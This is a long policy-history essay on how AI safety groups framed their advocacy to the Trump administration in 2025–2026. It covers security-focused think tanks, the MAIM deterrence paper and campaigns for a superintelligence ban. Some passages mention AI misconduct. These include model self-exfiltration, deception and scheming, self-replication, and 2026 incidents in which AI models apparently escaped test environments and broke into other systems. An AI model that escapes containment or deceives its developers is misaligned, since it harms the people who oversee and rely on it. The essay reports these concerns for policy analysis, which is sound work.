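Coefficient has already faced this charge. Asked about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger told Smith that it definitely was not, and that it had no comparable personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient would be expected to deny this whether or not it was true. A more substantial step came on 22 October 2026. Manifund reports that, by default, Coefficient and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and will donate the shares to the Against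 Malaria Foundation, so that nobody can say their policy grants protect an investment. This answers the charge for Coefficient's own investments, but not for the holdings of donors who come to it for advice, who are expected to bring the new money.

Astralis is stricter and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It can do this because it has more than a dozen other donors, none of them dominant. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, by contrast, is a stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's co-founders leads its AI resilience team. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for that team's work. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders could not yet check whether they included any critics of OpenAI.

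## Groups that presented safety as security and American leadership

Grantees in Washington had to decide within weeks of the inauguration how to talk to the new administration. About a week after Vance's Paris speech in February 2025, the technology newsletter Tech Brew asked AI safety groups for their reaction. *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reported that some of the groups described the need for safety in terms that suited Trump's stated goals.

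One of these groups was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco. Its executive director, Varun Krovi, recommended export controls on chips and federal support for domestic chip manufacturing. He called these concrete steps toward AI safety that fit the administration's commitment to innovation, adding, "They are two sides of the same coin." By "they" he may have meant the two chip policies, or safety and innovation. Someone worried only about China could also support both policies. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, the polling group, likewise mentioned a "strategic advantage over China" alongside preventing catastrophic risks.

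The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit with corporate members, instead announced the same week that it was backing away from policy advocacy to build risk-management tools for those members.

### Why a government that wants to win might also make AI safer

Supporters of the security and leadership framing expected officials to take useful steps for their own reasons, even if they were not yet convinced that people might lose control of AI. They applied this reasoning to five subjects.

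The first is theft, since a spy who copies a model's weights gets for nothing what cost billions of dollars to produce. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), the think tank that Caleb Watney co-founded, told the White House that companies would not protect the weights well enough without help. American developers were "locked in a race with each other", it said, so a company that paid for defences against Chinese state hackers risked falling behind one that didn't. IFP wanted the government to make good security affordable. Better security would also address worries about catastrophe, because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards.

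Another grantee, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), included misbehaving models among security threats. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) lists "preventing self-exfiltration", which means stopping a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers, among the research priorities for protecting models. Many of the access controls that would hinder a spy would also hinder a misbehaving model.

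IFP and IAPS both supported export controls, and both thought China's progress depended heavily on access to American chips. Countries might also find it easier to agree on rules for the most capable models if few of them could train such models, but neither group gave the White House that reason for the controls.

Advocates hardly need to reframe bioweapons and cyberattacks as security concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its submission (ARI 2025), described them as the most plausible catastrophic risks from AI over the next four years. A national security official and a catastrophic-risk researcher would want much the same screening of synthetic DNA orders.

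Finally, IFP wrote that the armed forces are slower to use AI systems because the systems behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar surroundings and nobody can see clearly how they reach decisions. It therefore proposed an interpretability research programme as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, and suggested that defence agencies could coordinate it.

Presenting safety as a matter of security and American leadership works only where those goals overlap with the goals of safety researchers. It gives the government no reason to ask an American company to wait before training a larger model. It may also lead to narrower work than safety researchers want. For example, an army could be satisfied that a targeting system works in bad weather without anyone learning whether a far more capable system would deceive its developers.

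### What the groups asked for in March 2025

The White House gave everyone the same opportunity to make this case by inviting comments on its future AI Action Plan until 15 March (Federal Register, 2025). It asked which policies would sustain American dominance and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation, so even sceptical groups had to answer a question that took dominance as the goal.

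The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, accepted the aim of American AI dominance outright. In *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) called for a "promote and protect" approach to it. They wanted faster data centre construction and fewer regulatory barriers, and criticised European rules as overly burdensome. They supported tighter chip controls, stronger security at AI companies, and better screening by gene synthesis suppliers and by laboratories that run experiments remotely for customers. They also asked the administration to prioritise regular talks with China about AI security.

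Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) paid more attention to harms within the US. It asked for AI incident reporting programmes, whistleblower protection, and biosecurity safeguards. It also wanted the government to coordinate export controls with allies and rigorously check whether they work. According to Just Security, an online journal that compared the main submissions, CSET also wanted standard ways for people to challenge harmful decisions made with AI, a request similar to those made by civil rights groups.

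IFP offered the clearest bargain. In its proposed "Special Compute Zones", the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants so that companies could build computing clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, the companies would have to accept security requirements strong enough for a contest with a hostile state. IFP also wanted the Defense Department to build a pilot data centre that could withstand routine attacks by the best state hackers, which it said no AI training centre could yet do.

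Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had supported CNAS, CSET, IFP and IAPS, but these groups described the danger differently, as the table shows.

| Group | Requests that would also lower catastrophic risk | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chip controls, security at AI companies, gene synthesis screening, talks with China | Absent from its summary of recommendations |
| CSET | Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, biosecurity safeguards, tests of AI systems | Absent from its summary of recommendations |
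| IFP | Secure data centres, interpretability research, government tests, controls on more chips | Not named; it discusses unexpected behaviour in military systems |
| IAPS | Controls on more chips, security standards for weights, government tests | Tests for deception, scheming and automated AI research |
| ARI | Safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, gene synthesis screening, tests of companies' defences | A wish that systems "stay under human control" |

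IAPS came closest to naming loss of control of AI, the danger that the White House would leave out of its plan in July. It adopted Trump's phrase about global AI dominance and warned that China was only about six months behind. It also asked the standards agency NIST to extend its testing guidance to collusion between AI agents, deception and scheming by models, and models' ability to automate AI research. Researchers who fear losing control of AI study the same three topics, but IAPS presented them as capabilities "relevant" to national security, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. IAPS and CNAS had the same large donor, so the donor's identity can't explain why IAPS raised loss of control and CNAS's summary omitted it.

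The groups also differed over how to save the US AI Safety Institute, which had just come close to large staff cuts. ARI wanted to "empower" it and send its findings to the National Security Council. IFP proposed giving it a clear national security mission and warned that without one its staff would mostly write guidelines. IAPS was willing to restructure, move or replace it as long as some federal body kept testing models and developing standards. Most of the groups were willing to give up the institute's original purpose or name three months before Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it.

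IFP and IAPS both wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed to stay within the limits on exports to China. IFP argued that although the H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training a model, its faster memory makes it about 20% faster at running the finished model. Running models quickly had become more valuable because newer models use large amounts of computing while they answer a question, and developers train them partly on text that other models generate. IFP suggested controlling any data-centre chip whose built-in memory moves more than two terabytes per second. The H20 moves four, and China's best chip at the time moved 1.6.

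IFP also warned that a smuggler with 60 shell companies could collect about 100,000 advanced chips, because existing rules let companies in most countries import up to 1,700 each without a licence. It proposed lowering that limit in suspected smuggling centres and allowing more chips if they had features such as location checks. IAPS argued that a Chinese company short of chips would have to choose between research and deployment, because AI companies use an estimated 60% to 80% of their computing to serve customers.

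Critics of chip controls also appealed to American leadership. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, told the White House that reactive controls hurt American companies abroad without meaningfully slowing China. If an official accepts that view, a group that argues for the controls only because they help America win has few arguments left.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), Jason Green-Lowe's lobbying group, proposed the strictest requirement of these groups, mandatory national security audits by third parties. In its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), CAIP strongly agreed with the White House that good policy could secure American leadership, but called today's AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". It also wanted AI developers to take part in simulated emergencies, including AI-enabled drone and cyber attacks. The group closed later that year for lack of donors.

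### One proposal before and after January 2025

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), founded in 1945 by veterans of the Manhattan Project, published the same proposal before and after the change of government. Comparing the two versions helps show what the new language changed.

The earlier text is FAS's 2024 memo to Congress, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee identify themselves in the memo as IAPS researchers, so the two organisations shared the work. They wanted AI developers to tell the government when tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. A federal office would assess the report and pass it to the right agency, which could help repair the affected systems before the ability became public knowledge.

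The later text is one item in *Securing American AI Leadership*, FAS's March 2025 response to the White House. FAS repeated the description of the threat almost word for word, including the fear that models might "autonomously replicate and spread", but changed its request.

| Part of the proposal | 2024 memo to Congress | March 2025 submission | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models that copy themselves | The same, in nearly identical sentences | Yes |
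| Reports by developers | Congress should require them | Developers "could confidentially report" | No, now optional |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No threshold | Dropped |
| Office that receives reports | The Bureau of Industry and Security, with $8 million a year | "A government agency" | Yes, but vaguer |
| Response | Working groups on listed dangers, including loss of control | Working groups, with no list of subjects | Yes, but vaguer |
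| Purpose | More time for defenders to prepare | The same, plus American leadership in safe innovation | Yes, with a new reason |

The difference is partly explained by the change in audience. Congress can create a legal duty, and the White House often can't. FAS said it had adapted a proposal meant for Congress, and it linked to the original. A submission covering 22 proposals also had less room for detail than a memo about one. Even the 2024 proposal listed steps that a president could take alone, and it warned that the next administration might cancel the reporting rules in Biden's order.

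That explanation is incomplete. Biden had based his reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Trump could still use. FAS could have asked him to do so but did not. Most likely, FAS dropped the compulsory part because it saw no chance of getting it, and kept the rest.

A second FAS text shows that the wording shifted further during 2025. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) asked the government in June to fund research that would make AI "reliable and secure". He cited a poll in which only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI, and argued that better research would help American AI spread around the world. He also quoted Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to support funding research through prizes and partnerships.

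Much of the research itself carried over from the March submission from IAPS. His paragraph on protecting hardware matches the one in that submission word for word, and the paragraph on AI agents is nearly the same. The heading over the agents paragraph changed from "Agent safety and multi-agent interaction" in March to "Agent metrology, infrastructure, and security" in June (metrology is the science of measurement). The June list of abilities to test also left out automated AI research, which many people in the field consider the most dangerous of all.

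Still, FAS let its writers use different vocabularies. In mid-2025 it published *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a much larger CAISI. The memo's title fits Republican priorities, but its text discusses catastrophic risks, loss of human control and models that might seek power. It also proposes that the government study whether it needs new legal powers, such as the power to demand access to models for testing. It recommends a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year, compared with about $10 million for CAISI at the time. The memo came from the same FAS fellowship on AI safety policy as the June paper. FAS was still recruiting fellows under the "AI safety" name in 2026, when *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* introduced a new group.

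FAS also received money from the Future of Life Institute, which openly criticised the AI race. FAS (2024) announced $1.5 million from the institute to study how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cybersecurity. The money paid for a separate project, which ended in May 2026. The partnership lasted even though FAS promised the White House American leadership.

### Who changed their language and who did not

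Some groups that spoke about national security in 2025 had long worked on the subject. Georgetown opened CSET in 2019, with Open Philanthropy as its main founding donor, to study what new technologies mean for security. Its 2025 submission drew on research about China, chips and AI testing that it had been publishing for years.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, has a similar claim. It said in *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025) that its comments came from eight years of working groups and private meetings on reducing AI risk. Open Philanthropy also gave it $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips.

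CNAS is a mixed case. Its researchers proposed ways to stop chip smuggling in 2023 and wrote about security features inside chips in early 2024, so its requests on those subjects in March 2025 were not new. In June 2024 two of them, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, published a report on the "emerging catastrophic risks" of AI. Both then contributed to the March 2025 submission, whose summary refers to "potential risks to national security". CNAS was a security organisation throughout, but it had used the language of catastrophe when the government was receptive to that language.

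IAPS changed more, because its founding concern was advanced AI rather than defence, but it had already published its paper on verifying the location of chips in April 2024, under Biden. The groups that changed most in early 2025 had mainly asked for rules for developers, which the new administration had just rejected. Groups that already worked on chips and weapons could mostly keep their requests and change how they presented them.

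### *Superintelligence Strategy*

The same month, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. The paper made a far more ambitious security argument, borrowing heavily from nuclear strategy. Unlike the submissions to the White House, it argued against trying to dominate.

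Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin with AI systems that can do AI research without people. Many thousands of copies could work around the clock to build better successors, a process the three call an intelligence recursion. The state that ran it might gain a decisive military advantage or lose control of the result. A rival would have good reason to fear either outcome and would want to stop the project before it succeeded.

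*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival state could probably sabotage a bid for AI dominance. The rival might begin by spying on the project, then have hackers or insiders secretly damage a training run, then attack the power supply or cooling, and at the extreme bomb the data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide and full of delicate equipment, so wrecking one costs much less than building it. The paper calls the resulting standoff, in which each side holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects sabotage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

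They think this standoff already exists and that governments should keep it stable. They suggest that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and consider inspections so that nobody attacks because of a false alarm. They reject a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence because China would notice and respond.

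Deterrence doesn't work on terrorists, who may not fear retaliation. The second part of the strategy is therefore nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous capabilities away from hostile actors. Governments would track advanced chips roughly as they track nuclear material, AI companies would guard their model weights, and developers would build in safeguards that make public models refuse to help create a pathogen.

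The third part is competitiveness. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for the United States to make advanced AI chips at home, because a Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut off the supply, and to adopt AI in its armed forces and economy. It also calls for laws that settle who is responsible for what AI agents do. Krovi's two proposals to Tech Brew, export controls and domestic chipmaking, fall under the second and third parts. The deterrence part would have been harder to describe as aligned with the administration, because MAIM is supposed to discourage the lead that the administration wanted.

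Critics focused on deterrence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that rivals could not see enough of each other's AI development for it to work. A state can count buildings and chips from outside, but a better training method may leave no visible trace, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently surprised American observers with a strong model built on modest resources. A government might miss the crucial step and act too late, or attack a harmless project for fear of missing it.

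Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfect information. They argued that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets from foreign intelligence services, so a state planning a bid for dominance would have to assume that rivals might find out. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that sabotage would come too late, but a weaker one to the fear of mistaken attacks, because a state acting on partial information will sometimes be wrong.

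Researchers at RAND, including Michael Mazarr, objected to the nuclear comparison. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, but MAIM requires a state to strike first, against research in peacetime, which might start the war the strategy aims to prevent. Sabotage might also only delay a project, and states could harden their computing or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that they had never claimed the two situations were identical, and that states would be tempted to sabotage rival projects whether or not anyone wrote about it. They added that quiet cyberattacks would come long before missiles.

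Another difficulty with MAIM is deciding when a bid for dominance has begun, because AI research is becoming automated gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja accept some vagueness because uncertainty about the limit can make a state cautious, but it can also make each side believe that the other has already crossed it. This difficulty matters less for the nonproliferation part, which a government could adopt even if it thought MAIM was mistaken.

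### After the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its plan, CNAS released *Noteworthy* (2025), in which its researchers commented on the plan passage by passage. CNAS (2024) had done the same with Biden's national security memorandum on AI nine months earlier, so the format was not a sign of approval or protest. It suited CNAS, which takes no institutional positions and publishes its experts' views as their own.

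Its researchers kept arguing for managing risk, now in the new terms. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, the November report by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), is subtitled "Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership". Janet Egan, its first author, also opposed outright sales of advanced chips to China. She rejected the idea that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, and with Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing policy, she proposed renting out computing power instead. The security framing helped her criticize the government here, because she could accuse it of weakening its own lead. The framing would have been less useful for complaining that American developers did not have to publish safety reports.

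ARI also praised parts of later policy. In its June 2026 statement, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (Rocco), it welcomed instructions to update the military's policy on autonomous weapons and to hire more technical staff. The memorandum also directed agencies to speed up their use of AI in defence and intelligence. ARI's support was consistent with its March 2025 submission, in which it asked for AI to become "a force for national strength".

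FAS, by contrast, published an article in September 2026 criticising the reliance on voluntary rules. According to the article, treating them as permanent leads to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Eighteen months earlier, FAS had asked the White House for an early warning system that companies could report to voluntarily.

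## Groups that openly opposed the race

The think tanks that promised to strengthen American leadership were answering the White House's question of how to keep the United States dominant in AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and several smaller campaigns disputed that goal. They wanted governments to stop everyone, including American companies, from building superintelligence, which FLI defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

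### Why it might not matter who wins

A missile makes a country stronger because it does what the country's officers tell it to do, but people who oppose the AI race think nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system obey in the same way. Aaron Scher of MIRI said so in November 2026 on TVW, Washington State's public affairs channel. He said companies are aiming for AI far smarter than all humans, and that if anyone builds it with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong".

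Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, argues in his essay *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents would take power from the people who built them. If he is right, the United States and China would be equally unable to control such a system, whichever built it first. The harm would cross borders, and neither country would gain the advantage they are racing for.

Racing also makes the bad outcome more likely. A company that fears being overtaken will spend less time on tests, and a government with the same fear has little reason to make it wait. Warnings are also less persuasive, because people answer each one by saying that China won't stop.

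Opponents of the race object to safety groups that talk about winning because an organisation that spends two years telling senators that good testing keeps America ahead has taught them to judge every safety measure by that standard. Stopping, the measure these opponents care about most, is bound to fail it. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, Mark Brakel (2025), FLI's policy director, made a related complaint about the industry. He accused companies such as DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft of lobbying tactics that included presenting regulation as surrender to China, and he wanted people in the field to demand that the companies' lobbying match their public statements on safety.

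How convincing the argument is depends on how likely one thinks it is that people would lose control. According to Scher, the median AI researcher in a survey by the research group AI Impacts saw about a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. MIRI's own estimate is far higher, but its researchers seem right to say that even 10% would be an extraordinary risk for a government to accept. Still, the lower figure weakens the claim that it doesn't matter who wins. In the other 90% of cases humanity survives, quite possibly with somebody in control of the system, and then it matters a good deal whether that is Washington or Beijing.

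The argument also depends on what a country would do with a lead. A lead is worth something if the country would use the extra time to learn how to control these systems, and a formal literature examines when that holds. The argument does not cover weaker AI. Countries can win a race to build better drones or hacking tools because people stay in charge of them. FLI accepts this and says it wants controllable AI tools for health, energy and education.

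### What FLI told the White House

FLI's submission to the March 2025 consultation on the AI Action Plan came from Jason Van Beek, who had advised John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, for 20 years. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) asked for a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves. It also asked the government to require an off-switch on every advanced system. The switch would halt a system automatically when it behaved dangerously, and only a person could restart it. The most capable systems would have a dead-man's switch, which stops a machine unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue.

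Van Beek's proposals were stricter than anything the security-minded groups had asked for, but he gave reasons that could appeal to a Trump adviser. He began with protecting the presidency, warning that autonomous systems or rival authorities could undermine executive power. He proposed a council of religious representatives, co-led by the White House Faith Office and the president's science office, to advise on the ethics of AI. He justified a ban on AI with superhuman powers of persuasion partly by citing Trump's January order, which called for AI free of "engineered social agendas". He also asked the Labor Secretary to track job losses state by state.

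Many of Van Beek's other proposals could have come from a defence think tank. Van Beek wanted export controls on the most dangerous AI models, including those that companies give away. The chips running these models would need a licence renewed by signals from authorised servers, and would shut down if the signals stopped or the chips left an approved area. AI companies would get privileged access to the electricity grid only if they protected their systems from foreign theft, and they would have to report critical security incidents within 72 hours.

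Van Beek wrote that by leading in AI the United States could promote human flourishing "while maintaining global dominance". The best-known critic of the race was now using the administration's own phrase, seven weeks after Trump's order put it into policy. The Federation of American Scientists had softened its request for the new administration, but Van Beek adapted his reasons and kept a moratorium at the top of his list.

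His wording still causes a problem because a moratorium on the most advanced systems is hard to combine with dominance in the technology unless other countries stop too, and none of his six recommendations proposes an agreement with China. He also does not explain in the submission what would happen if only Americans stopped. The White House included neither the moratorium nor the off-switches in its July plan.

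### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, addressed to the public. The statement, which doesn't mention America or China, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

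AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, and FLI later reported almost 65,000. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists early signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry.

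Signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with FLI's 2023 open letter, which had asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text because the prohibition would lift when scientists agree on safety. Someone who expects them to agree soon could see it as a safety requirement, while someone who doesn't could see it as close to a permanent ban.

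That looseness probably attracted more signatures, but it left open who would measure the consensus and how a regulator would recognise superintelligence before a company had finished building it. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, was even looser in describing the accompanying poll. It found that 5% supported unregulated development, but he claimed that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence.

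The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that no broader group had ever signed an open letter on AI safety than the one that signed the statement, which it linked to its own 2023 letter on extinction risk. The center's lobbying arm had been telling reporters that chip policy and safety fitted Trump's goals. People who argued in terms of security and people who opposed the race often agreed about the danger, and some read each other's letters with sympathy.

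### Building a movement around "pro-human" AI

FLI then tried to move from a list of famous names to a coalition of organisations. In early January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which retells a report by The Verge, says guests did not know who else was coming until they arrived. FLI had invited technology executives to its 2017 conference on beneficial AI, but it kept the industry out of this meeting.

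The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI released on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five headings. One, "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the October demand almost word for word. Others call for off-switches and forbid AI designed to copy itself or resist shutdown. By late November, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, and listed supporters included unions, churches and conservative family groups.

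Only seven of the 33 principles come under the heading about keeping humans in charge. The rest deal with monopolies, children's attachment to chatbots, privacy, family life and the legal liability of companies. This range is how a teachers' union and a conservative institute for family studies could endorse the same document, but it also makes it hard to know how many endorsers care about superintelligence. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, added a statement supporting "the spirit" of the principles and listing eight policies of its own, from collective bargaining to copyright. None of the eight mentions superintelligence.

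Another signatory, Mustafa Suleyman, set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025. He presumably believes Microsoft can meet the conditions. His signature suggests that the clause does not constrain people who are optimistic about safety, at least until a government writes it into law.

FLI also bought advertising. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced on 9 February that the campaign, Protect What's Human, could spend up to $8 million, beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI has not published the final cost. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, put the spending in that state at $1.2 million for television, streaming and online ads. At $8 million, the campaign would cost more than all the grants FLI listed for 2025 combined.

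The ads appeal to patriotism and family life, saying that "our hands built America" and that no machine can feel proud of its work or raise a child to be good. FLI promoted the launch with a statement from Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The quoted text does not mention extinction or loss of control. That omission was sensible if the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, is right that people rank existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

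The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) money comes mainly from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks nonprofits, values the gift at $665.8 million. FLI turned part of it into an endowment and says it accepts no money from Big Tech. It took in only $624,714 of new income in 2023.

Buterin has since distanced himself from the campaigns. According to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a report by the cryptocurrency exchange BingX, he complained in March 2026 that FLI had moved from a wide agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy. He had expected FLI to cash out $10 million to $25 million of the tokens he gave it, but it raised about $500 million from them. Because he had given the money without conditions, FLI did not have to choose between its largest donor and its campaign, as a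 group that relied on yearly grants might have.

### The Pro-Human Assembly and the China question

On 15 September 2026 FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which by FLI's count drew more than 650 people. The scheduled speakers included Senators Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, along with Bannon and the head of the AFL-CIO. Days earlier, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had come out in favour of slowing development after a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and broke into other systems.

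Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said, "No one can win the AI arms race" (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026). He compared advanced AI to an aircraft that doesn't respond to its pilots, which no government would allow to fly. He admitted that he had sometimes held back for fear of sounding alarmist, and said the time for toning down the rhetoric had passed.

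Casar answered the question Van Beek had left open by arguing that Chinese models benefit from American technology. Rules that slowed American developers would therefore slow Chinese ones too, and export controls would slow them further. The security-minded think tanks also believed that China depended on American chips, but they used the claim to argue for staying ahead. Casar's argument is reasonable as long as the dependence lasts. If Chinese companies learned to do without American models and chips, he would need the treaty that Sanders proposed at the same event, citing Reagan and Gorbachev's nuclear agreement as a precedent.

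Sanders and Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act earlier that month. It would ban developing or deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

The speakers on the programme had different fears. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, talked about unemployment and the dignity of work. He told the audience that God had given people dominion over the planet and that "we're not supposed to be tools for data collection and AI apps". Someone could accept this argument against how companies use people and still want America to build the most capable AI first.

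Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" that week. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University made a more careful objection in an interview for The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). He supports compulsory safety testing and wants companies to pay for harm their models cause, even during tests. But he thinks blanket mandates or vague agreements to slow down might do more harm than good. He attributes the recent incidents to careless design of products and tests, and thinks they would call for a slowdown only if improvements in AI capacity had caused them.

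This is a fair description of some of the summer's failures, which began with badly isolated test systems. An opponent of the race could reply that carelessness matters more as models improve, because a strong model in a badly isolated test system can break into a company, while a weak one does little. If so, capability and negligence both contributed, and better testing would help but wouldn't settle whether anyone should build the next model.

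### What a ban would involve

MIRI has done the most to explain how a prohibition could work. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Two months later, Scher and three colleagues released a draft international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states.

Under the draft agreement, members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Companies had passed that limit years before, and it is a hundredth of the level at which the Biden order made them report their work. Developers could still do smaller runs, but would have to declare those above 10²² operations and accept monitoring. People could keep using existing AI systems. Because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, the draft would also ban research that brings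 superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Chips are central to verification. Members would have to move any cluster more powerful than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. An international technical body would track new chips from the factory, inspect the facilities, and check how the chips were being used. States would also share intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Members could use trade restrictions against countries that did not join and, if those failed, act to disable a dangerous project.

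The chip provisions are the stronger part of the draft because very few companies can make advanced chips. A ban on research would be much harder to police, since a new training method can fit in a notebook. It would also restrict what scientists may study and publish. The limit on clusters would affect universities and small firms that nobody suspects of building superintelligence. Scher and his colleagues conceded that new methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it did not yet exist.

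The draft also shows that the two camps need some of the same tools. Think tanks that wanted to beat China had asked for chips that can report their location and for closer tracking of chip sales, and an inspector enforcing a treaty would need both. Export controls fit a treaty less well, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and an agreement is easier to verify while the suppliers are few and known.

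Other campaigns took the demand directly to legislators. ControlAI, which started in London and also works in Washington, briefs lawmakers in person. In Britain it asked members of Parliament to support a statement that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security and that the government should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. More than 100 had supported it by December 2025. The statement also welcomed specialised AI for science and medicine, which it distinguished from superintelligence, as FLI does.

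PauseAI relies on volunteers. Its American branch, PauseAI US, invited them to Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026 for its first national conference on grassroots lobbying. The program included meetings with their own congressional offices. The invitation's stated purpose was to prevent AI from destroying the world and to have fun doing so.

The proposals differ most in what would let development resume and who would decide.

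| Proposal | What would stop | What would let it resume | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | Not stated |
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Confidence that development can go ahead without catastrophe | An international technical body, with help from national intelligence services |
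| PauseAI's standing proposal | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Knowledge of how to build them safely, under democratic control | An international AI safety agency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Federal safety rules, for the temporary pause only | A new Cabinet-level agency |

The American bill is the only one of the four that a single legislature could pass, but it would bind only the United States.

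### Opposition to corporate power

In July 2025 more than 90 organisations, including unions and civil rights, consumer protection and environmental groups, endorsed a *People's AI Action Plan* in response to the White House's plan. They asked the government to put workers, families and public health ahead of technology and energy companies. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, helped organise the effort. Its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, said the White House plan "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms".

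These groups get little funding from donors who support work on catastrophic risk. AI Now has relied on general-purpose foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, and unions rely on members' dues. Their opposition to the race therefore does not depend on funders such as Coefficient Giving or Jaan Tallinn, and it would exist even if nobody worried about superintelligence.

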